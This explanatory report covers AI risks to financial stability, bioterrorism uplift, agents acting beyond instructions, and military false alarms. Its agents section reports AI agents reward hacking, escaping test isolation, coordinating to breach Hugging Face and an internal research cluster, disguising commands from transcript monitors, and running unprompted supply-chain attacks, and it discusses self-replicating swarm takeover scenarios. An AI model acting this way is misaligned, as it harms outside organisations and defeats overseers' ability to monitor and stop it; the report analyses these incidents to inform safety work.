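Firms often make payments with money that they expect to receive the same day. Suppose a solvent firm has $5 million in cash, is due to receive $48 million at noon and must pay out $50 million at two o'clock. If the payment system breaks down at eleven and returns at one, the $48 million can still arrive before the firm has to pay. If it doesn't arrive in time but the firm must still pay through other channels, the firm is $45 million short. Its creditors may then miss their own payments. Anyone with cash will be tempted to hold on to it, because outsiders can't easily tell a firm with a broken connection from one that has run out of money.

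A fault at a supplier that many banks share can put hundreds of firms in this position at once. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI speeds up the discovery of security flaws and could raise the risk to the whole system through shared infrastructure and common providers. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that an earlier IMF analysis found that extreme losses from a cyber incident could strain firms' funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets.

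Backup payment systems and emergency central-bank loans are the usual safeguards. A backup fails if it runs on the same supplier's software as the main system, or if attackers have corrupted the records that both use, since nobody can then be sure who has paid. A central bank could lend the firm its missing $45 million, but only through a payment channel that still works. JPMorgan's software bug in November was too brief to test these safeguards much. But the recent Microsoft and Google cloud outages led the Bank of England to warn financial institutions not to rely on a single provider of critical software, Milliken and Seers reported.

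### How the authorities have responded

Authorities reacted to AI systems with strong hacking ability mainly by telling banks to prepare for faster attacks. On 15 May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury called the newest models a step-change in capability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They told firms to get better at detecting, containing and recovering from attacks. The ECB gave large euro-area banks until 31 October to submit plans for doing so, according to GRIP's *ECB urges eurozone banks to step up action on AI-enabled cyber threats*. UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade association, concluded from the Bank of England's July report that AI could leave firms less time to fix security flaws and cause more disruption. Patching faster can also cause outages.

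The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, took the warning to the G20 governments in August. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote that AI-driven changes in cyber risk could undermine confidence across the whole market. He pointed especially to firms' reliance on a few outside suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and asked banks to make sure they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. By November the Bank of England judged that more sophisticated agents and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

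Work on correlated trading is at an earlier stage. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that the risks from AI would probably increase, perhaps rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was using simulations to study whether AI agents might herd and amplify a sell-off. The Bank said this in April in reply to a parliamentary committee that had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach.

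The Financial Stability Board (2026) was particularly concerned at its June meeting that a combination of shocks could trigger several weaknesses at once. A payment outage might cause only delays on a quiet day, but during a market fall it could stop funds from meeting their lenders' demands and force them to sell assets.

### How AI could steady markets

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* listed better risk management, easier trading and closer market monitoring among AI's possible benefits. Banks also use AI to detect attacks and recover from them, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. If AI cuts a payment outage from two days to two hours, many firms may avoid running short of cash.

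AI traders can also stabilise prices directly. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues mixed language models with traders who bought and sold at random, and twice changed the asset's true value without warning. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models, because the models agreed with each other and were right.

The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When every trader was a language model, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. But the commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the experiment shows how much harm a shared false belief can do without testing how easily a rumour would create one.

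Some models are harder to fool than others, but some false stories fooled all three that Wang and Saxena tested. When they replayed four real hoaxes, all three models sold every time on one of them, a fake company press release from 2000. The models differed on two others, a 2013 tweet from a hacked news agency account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. OpenAI's model held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on those two and nearly always noted that the news needed confirmation, while DeepSeek's sold almost every time. Google's seemed to have memorized the 2013 tweet and sold in only 28% of cases, but it sold in 96% when the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President". Mixing the three models in equal numbers reduced the fall in the simulated 2010-sized crash to 12.8%, from 17.3% with DeepSeek's model alone. It did not prevent the crash that followed the invented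 headline, because all three models sold on that.

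## Could AI help a small group cause mass deaths with a biological or chemical weapon?

A chemical weapon spreads a manufactured poison, while a biological weapon spreads a disease or a toxin from a living organism. Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons, nine between 1970 and 2019 according to a count cited in Righetti (2025), *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. But a new contagious disease can kill millions, as COVID-19 did, so even a small increase in the chance of a successful attack could cause many deaths on average. The worry is that a chatbot could give a few untrained people the help they would otherwise need from an expert.

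### Why knowledge is only one barrier

An attacker has to want to cause mass deaths, learn how to make a weapon, get the materials, acquire the hands-on skill, make enough of it and deliver it before the police notice. A language model mainly supplies knowledge. How much that adds to the risk depends on what else potential attackers lack.

Suppose 1,000 people want to make a weapon, 100 of them know how, and only 10, all among those 100, have the skill. If AI gives all 1,000 the knowledge, still only 10 could succeed. If it also teaches the skill to half of the other 990, the number rises to 505. The experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single technical step blocks every attempt, or that removing one would make success certain.

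The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, Righetti estimates. After several failed attempts to make biological weapons, it turned to nerve gas, which it released on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Chemical weapons and biological agents that don't pass from person to person harm only the people directly exposed to them, so an attacker who wants many more victims has to make far more of the agent or spread it much better. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and an official American estimate of a mass-casualty attack assumed about 20,000 times as much material. A contagious virus is spread mostly by the people it infects. Risk researchers therefore concentrate on epidemics, although Righetti notes that the same AI capabilities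 could also increase the danger from chemical weapons, which his model leaves out.

Few people have both the motive and the ability to carry out such an attack. The biosecurity researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that "most people don't want to do terrorism." But some people with violent aims already use chatbots. University of Cambridge research found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI tools, including to design explosive devices, according to the Irish Times. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons, according to a New York Times analysis summarised on the Greek news site Enikos.

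### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

AI models do very well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In a 2025 test of troubleshooting in virology experiments, virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better still.

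*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. 77 of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from its genetic code. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

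Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had the internet but no AI. But 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

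The trial could easily have missed a real effect on its main result. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But so few participants succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by the team that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

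An attacker's task would also differ from the participants'. Hong and colleagues made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants could work only in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer.

How much newer models would help depends partly on what held the AI group back. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn some manual skills better by watching than by reading. If manual skill was the main obstacle, a more knowledgeable chatbot would change little. The models also made mistakes, such as suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and materials. RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect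 advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Newer models may well make fewer such errors.

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI systems could do. Their result is good evidence that mid-2025 models, despite high test scores, did not enable most beginners to do a virologist's laboratory work, but it is weak evidence about later models.

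### GovAI's estimate of expected deaths

Righetti, who was also a senior author of the laboratory trial, built a risk model at GovAI that converts a trial result into deaths. It covers individuals and groups of up to five who make a known virus themselves, and it counts an outbreak as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die. The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × share able to make the virus × share able to manage the rest of the plan × share who try in a year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

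Righetti asks what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a laboratory trial, AI would have to enable ten more in every hundred science graduates to make a complex virus. In the second, it would have to help graduates write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The table below gives his inputs for three groups of people, and its last row is the product of the others. "The rest of the plan" includes getting the materials and avoiding detection.

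| | Biologists with relevant doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else with the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus, without AI → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to manage the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 1.6 → 34.3 | 0.5 → 10.4 |

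Without AI, 1% of the 20 million science graduates could make the virus, and 26% of those could manage the remaining steps, which leaves 52,000 capable people. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, there is one attack about every 640 years. With AI, 572,000 are capable and the share who try each year doubles, so there is one attack about every 29 years.

The three groups add up to 8 attacks per 1,000 years without AI and 57 with it. Righetti assumes that one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he drew each input many times from a range instead of multiplying single values.

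In the model, an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people on average, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Multiplying the single values gives roughly double those figures because Righetti reports the median of his simulated results, and a few enormous epidemics raise an average much more than a median. The yearly figures are averages over many years. About 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic, and the remaining year might have millions of deaths. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year, using an American government figure for the value of a life.

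Changing the inputs separately shows where the sevenfold rise comes from.

| What AI changes | Epidemics per 1,000 years | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 1 |
| Only science graduates' laboratory success | 4.7 | 2.9 times |
| Laboratory success in all three groups | 6.9 | 4.2 times |
| Only willingness to try | 2.0 | 1.3 times |
| Laboratory success and willingness | 11.4 | 7.0 times |

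Laboratory success has the largest effect, but a trial would directly measure it only for the graduates. About two-thirds of the total increase depends on Righetti's further assumptions that AI would double the success rate of biologists with doctorates, raise everyone else's tenfold, and make people without biology doctorates twice as willing to try.

Skill and willingness reinforce each other. Someone who expects a year of work for a 1% chance of success will rarely start, while three months of work for a 20% chance might tempt more people. Righetti also estimates that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles, so only about 8% of those who put in one month would last a year. An AI system would therefore add many capable attackers only if it helped people quickly.

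Willingness is also the hardest input to estimate. For biologists with doctorates, Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 per million each year, a factor of 100. He bases this range partly on a database of 13 cases in which people pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and partly on comparisons with crimes such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. Plots that police stopped quietly may never have become public. The range for deaths per epidemic is just as wide, from 100,000 to 10 million, but this input multiplies the results with and without AI equally.

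Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, that AI made success on the trial's core tasks about 1.3 times as likely, implies a much smaller increase in risk than Righetti's scenario. If AI raised everyone's laboratory success by that much and nobody became more willing to attempt an attack, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% to about 0.20%. If it helped only people without a doctorate in biology, the risk would rise only to about 0.16%, because biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. But the trial doesn't firmly exclude Righetti's threshold. At the upper end of the interval around its main result, AI would have increased the share of participants who finished by roughly ten percentage points, though on simplified tasks.

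### What experts forecast

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed Righetti's model. Their median estimates had the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. According to GovAI's web summary, Righetti also concluded that the risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, but with about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The reviewers' estimates varied widely, and they had read a draft containing his numbers, which may have pulled their answers towards his.

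A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people would be in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities. This fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two are not independent, because he used answers from this survey to help set his inputs.

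One of the capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect AI to surpass humans on that test until after 2030, although it already had, according to WISH Pittsburgh. The experts' forecast for today is not necessarily 1.5%, because they gave that figure before Hong and colleagues found the wide gap between test scores and laboratory work, and some might now think the test matters less.

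Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, told The Irish Times that a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year, but he gave no probability.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics long argued that chatbots offer little that a search engine doesn't. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies in *Transformer* that getting one combined answer is starkly different from trying, and probably failing, to find the pieces yourself. When Hong and colleagues tested this comparison, their results supported the sceptics on completing the work and Götting on progress through the early steps.

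A stronger objection is that growing and handling viruses takes practice. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, makes this point in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which adds that knowing why an experiment failed is a skill no textbook can teach. But the virology test measures troubleshooting, and the latest models score 55–61% on it. A beginner may not be able to describe the problem well enough to get the right answer, however. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored only 28% on the same test.

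*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise threat models, better experiments, and more attention to AI built specifically for biology. Righetti's model and Hong and colleagues' trial partly meet the first two needs. But more trials may not settle the argument. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts think uplift is hard to measure because biological data vary and practical know-how plays a role.

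The call to focus on specialised models has gained support. According to Enikos, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk but that models designed for biology could change this. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used such models to design 16 viruses that infect and kill bacteria, not people. Righetti estimates that if AI could help attackers find a more dangerous human virus as well as make it, expected deaths would rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because each epidemic would be deadlier.

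### What developers have concluded

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Anthropic now assesses help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones. It found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the level for known weapons but not for novel ones. This finding concerns the help the model could give and isn't evidence that anyone has used it to make a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

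Outsiders can check these findings only in part. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, some developers let independent groups test their models for dangerous biological abilities, but those developers often decide what the tests cover, and no rule requires them to act on the results.

The main AI developers block suspicious requests, monitor accounts and vet users who want advanced biological features. Hong and colleagues switched off the safety filters, so a novice using a public chatbot should get less help than their participants did, unless the novice bypasses the filters or uses a model without them.

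Other safeguards work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. The United States introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA in 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire reported that biosecurity experts gave them measured praise. In Righetti's risk model, checks that halved the share of people able to get materials and escape detection would also halve the annual risk of an epidemic, from about 1% to 0.5% in the scenario with AI.

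## Could AI agents cause a catastrophe by acting beyond their instructions?

An AI agent can harm strangers without hostility or any wish for power, while pursuing an ordinary goal such as lowering a bill or passing a test. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a test. The damage was small. For similar behaviour to cause a catastrophe, agents would have to reach more important systems or keep going for longer before anyone stopped them.

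### How an ordinary task can harm outsiders

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to cut its data storage costs. The agent finds that old backups take up most of the space and deletes them. Costs fall, so the agent has succeeded by the only measure the hospital set. Nobody told it to keep the backups, because any employee would have known to keep them.

The harm depended on the agent's access as well as its overly narrow goal. If its account had let it read files but not delete them, it could only have recommended the deletion. Weak separation between systems can add to the risk. If the hospital first tries the agent on a practice system that shares a password with the real one, the trial could destroy real records. If 400 hospitals give the same agent the same instruction, they may all lose their backups in the same week, which is called a correlated failure.

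AI agents have already acted beyond their instructions on a small scale. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mention a coding system that wiped a live database although its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

Training can encourage such behaviour. Developers let agents attempt tasks and reinforce whatever earns a high score. When an agent earns a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Suppose a task is impossible, and an agent gets one point for passing and none for giving up. A shortcut that fools the scorer one time in 50 earns 0.02 points on average, so training favours it over giving up. If the developer deducts 10 points for cheating but catches only 1% of it, the average deduction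 is 0.1 points, and training still favours any shortcut that works more than one time in ten. If the developer catches at least 10% of cheating, the average deduction is at least one point, which is the most a shortcut can earn, so training no longer favours any shortcut.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The July breach began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw the agent had to use didn't allow a break-in.

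That explanation comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that on 8 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but some agents with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and to get online.

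By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks. Either way, the attack was unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check and the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

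The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

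The agents influenced one another. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But individual refusals offer little protection when there are many copies. If each of 100 agents independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all refuse is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

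OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. It later found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. An ordinary customer is therefore much less likely to set off such an attack.

The independent investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. To examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had successfully disguised some of the commands they ran. All the disguises they found were small in scale, but monitoring agents by reading transcripts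 depends on the transcripts being accurate.

### Other incidents and a simulated attack

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company had set up the tests wrongly, which gave the models access to the real internet. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In each case, a single agent acted without coordinating with others, according to AgenPress' *Dario Amodei (CEO di Anthropic)* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

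Most such incidents come to light by chance, so they are weak evidence of how often a model would attack outsiders, which a controlled test can measure better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a simulated environment in which some targets were out of bounds. Without being asked, the model completed a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that others will install) on those targets in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

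OpenAI's filters for hacking requests were off and no real system was at risk, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the public version. But a much lower rate could still matter. If safeguards cut the 29.2% rate a hundredfold, as they did for an earlier model in a different test, 100,000 comparable tasks would produce about 290 attacks.

### Three degrees of losing control

Stix and colleagues sort such events into three levels. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard, but still possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and ends in human extinction. The line between the first two is $1.4 billion in damage, a figure taken from a 2011 US government risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. Judged by cost, the Hugging Face breach was almost certainly a deviation.

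The researchers searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate a cost. They classed eight of the 12 as bounded loss of control and four as strict loss of control. For several of the 12, they used the cost of a past disaster as their estimate.

| Scenario | Basis for the estimate | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks banks and steals "billions" | The scenario's own wording | $3 billion |
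| AI systems cause rolling blackouts in the US and the EU | 5–15% of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion |
| AI security software locks administrators out of critical systems | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria | $13.3 trillion |
| An AI system helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | 25–35% of humanity dies, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion |

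Stix and colleagues estimate the damage in the security software scenario at $13.3 trillion, the midpoint between two bounds based on hurricanes. Hurricane Maria cost Puerto Rico about $90 billion in 2017, or 87% of its annual output, and the same share of American output gives the upper bound of $25.4 trillion. The lower bound of $1.28 trillion comes from Hurricane Sandy, which affected 22 million people in New York and New Jersey, with its damage scaled up to the whole country.

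Because the two bounds differ by a factor of 20, the midpoint depends mostly on the bound based on Maria. The geometric mean, which suits such a wide range better, is about $5.7 trillion. A hurricane also destroys houses, roads and power lines, while locking out administrators leaves most equipment intact. But undamaged regions can send help after a hurricane, and a nationwide failure would leave few such regions.

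The estimate for the lethal virus depends almost entirely on the dollar value assigned to each life. Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism implies more than $8 million per life, over 160 times the value used in the virus estimate. At that value, two billion deaths would cost about 34 times all the wealth in the world, so dollar figures mean little for the most severe catastrophes.

A more practical weakness is that the researchers use the same dollar figure for how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. They say the scenarios rarely give enough detail to estimate the difficulty of stopping an event separately. But the two can differ greatly. The Hugging Face breach cost little, yet agents re-established their message board on the same day that OpenAI finished rebuilding the service that had hosted the previous one.

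### What would turn an incident into a catastrophe

The July breach did limited harm largely because of its target. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data, and an intrusion there doesn't cut off anyone's electricity or medical care. The agents targeted it in an attempt to pass their test. An agent used by a hospital or a power company starts much closer to critical equipment and has legitimate access to some of it.

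Such an agent could do damage without attacking anything. On 4 July, a week before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents crashed the internal service that supplied them with software. A similar overload on a power company's control network could leave its operators unable to monitor the grid. But an accident is unlikely to cause a very long blackout, because someone would have to break many different machines or keep obstructing repairs.

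An agent could reach far more victims through a shared supplier. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The British simulation is worrying because it tested that kind of attack.

Harm can also spread well past the intended target. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, to attack Sony's PlayStation service. They also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many users lost access to Amazon, PayPal and Twitter, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Sony estimated its own loss at about $2.7 million in net revenue, while Microsoft's day-long outage in November 2026 cost an estimated $7 billion. If an agent that had escaped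 its developer's control caused an outage like Microsoft's, it could well count as a catastrophe under the American state laws, whose definition covers AI systems that evade control.

The response would also have to be slow. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several missed warnings. In late May, for example, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Eight days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. By the time OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, they had already been revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

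Delay matters most if agents can keep spreading. Suppose they start with one computer and double the number they control every 12 hours. They would control four computers after one day and 65,536 after eight days.

OpenAI has since paused some training and tightened its rules. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the monitoring may do worse against behaviour nobody has seen before.

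### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He granted that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a "persistent botnet", according to the passages in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked devices under one controller. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

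Anthropic's CEO warned that a more capable AI swarm, as badly misaligned with its developer's intentions as the one in July, could have caused catastrophic damage. He gave no probability for this. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that he used the warning to support a three-part plan for slowing AI development.

Many security specialists found the scenario implausible. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University said there is "no central switch to flip" because the internet consists of millions of routers from different manufacturers with different operating systems. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between the idea and reality.

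A swarm of AI agents also needs a large model and powerful chips, whereas an ordinary botnet runs a small program on each hijacked device at almost no cost. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that this need for computing power was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to its model can cut the agents off. Attackers who use a freely available model avoid that control but have to pay for the computing themselves.

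Anthropic tried to answer this objection in a research post on 12 October. It tested models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading ones. These models could already do many of the individual tasks needed to copy themselves to new machines but struggled to complete the whole process reliably, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). The company suggested that hijacked household devices could supply the computing power if several ran one model together. It estimated that small models could gain the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

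Running one model across many cheap devices would make it slow and fragile. If a copy needs 15 devices and each is online 95% of the time, all 15 are online at once only 46% of the time. Spare devices would help, but the agents would have to hijack those too. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to arrive, but pointed out that Anthropic had used a simulated network in which breaking into a device was trivial. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post.

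Others took the risk more seriously. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worried about a program that could improvise new ways to break into devices and had no central point where anyone could shut it down. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but said nobody yet knows how likely it is.

CBS News argues that takeover scenarios may also distract from nearer dangers. State-backed and criminal hackers already use groups of agents to automate attacks, and some have switched to freely available models after running into Claude's safeguards. "It's not going to do new stuff," Bailey said of AI in botnets. He expects it to change the economics of attack and defence by doing work that people now do. The July swarm spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. Human attackers have a clearer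 purpose, and a criminal who directs a thousand agents at a payment company would be trying to cause a loss.

Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that a swarm could cause a disaster without taking over the whole internet. The shortage of computing power offers the least protection against agents in an AI company's own data centres. OpenAI's agents didn't have to steal chips in July, because OpenAI was already supplying them. This also meant OpenAI could cut the agents off, and it began stopping the runs on 19 July, the day they gained control of the research cluster.

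## Could AI in military decisions start or widen a war?

OpenAI could cut off its own agents, but rival militaries cannot switch off each other's systems or be sure what those systems are doing. Most nuclear-armed governments say people will keep making the most serious decisions, so AI would most likely contribute to a war by giving those people wrong information or too little time to question it. Automatic systems could also attack each other before anyone had decided to fight.

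### False warnings

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the report, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to starting a war.

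That night the alarm had a technical check, radar, and a human one, Petrov. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and that the chance of a real attack starting on any given day is one in a million. About 99% of alarms would then be false. But if a separate radar also reports missiles, and it wrongly confirms an attack only one time in a thousand, the probability of a real attack rises from about 1% to about 91%.

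That jump depends on the two systems making unrelated mistakes. If both use similar AI software, and the radar repeats the satellites' error half the time, an alarm from both is still false 98% of the time. An officer who assumed they were independent would be almost certain of an attack that probably wasn't happening. Tension also weakens the check, because if leaders already think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that day, a single alarm is enough to raise their estimate to 91%.

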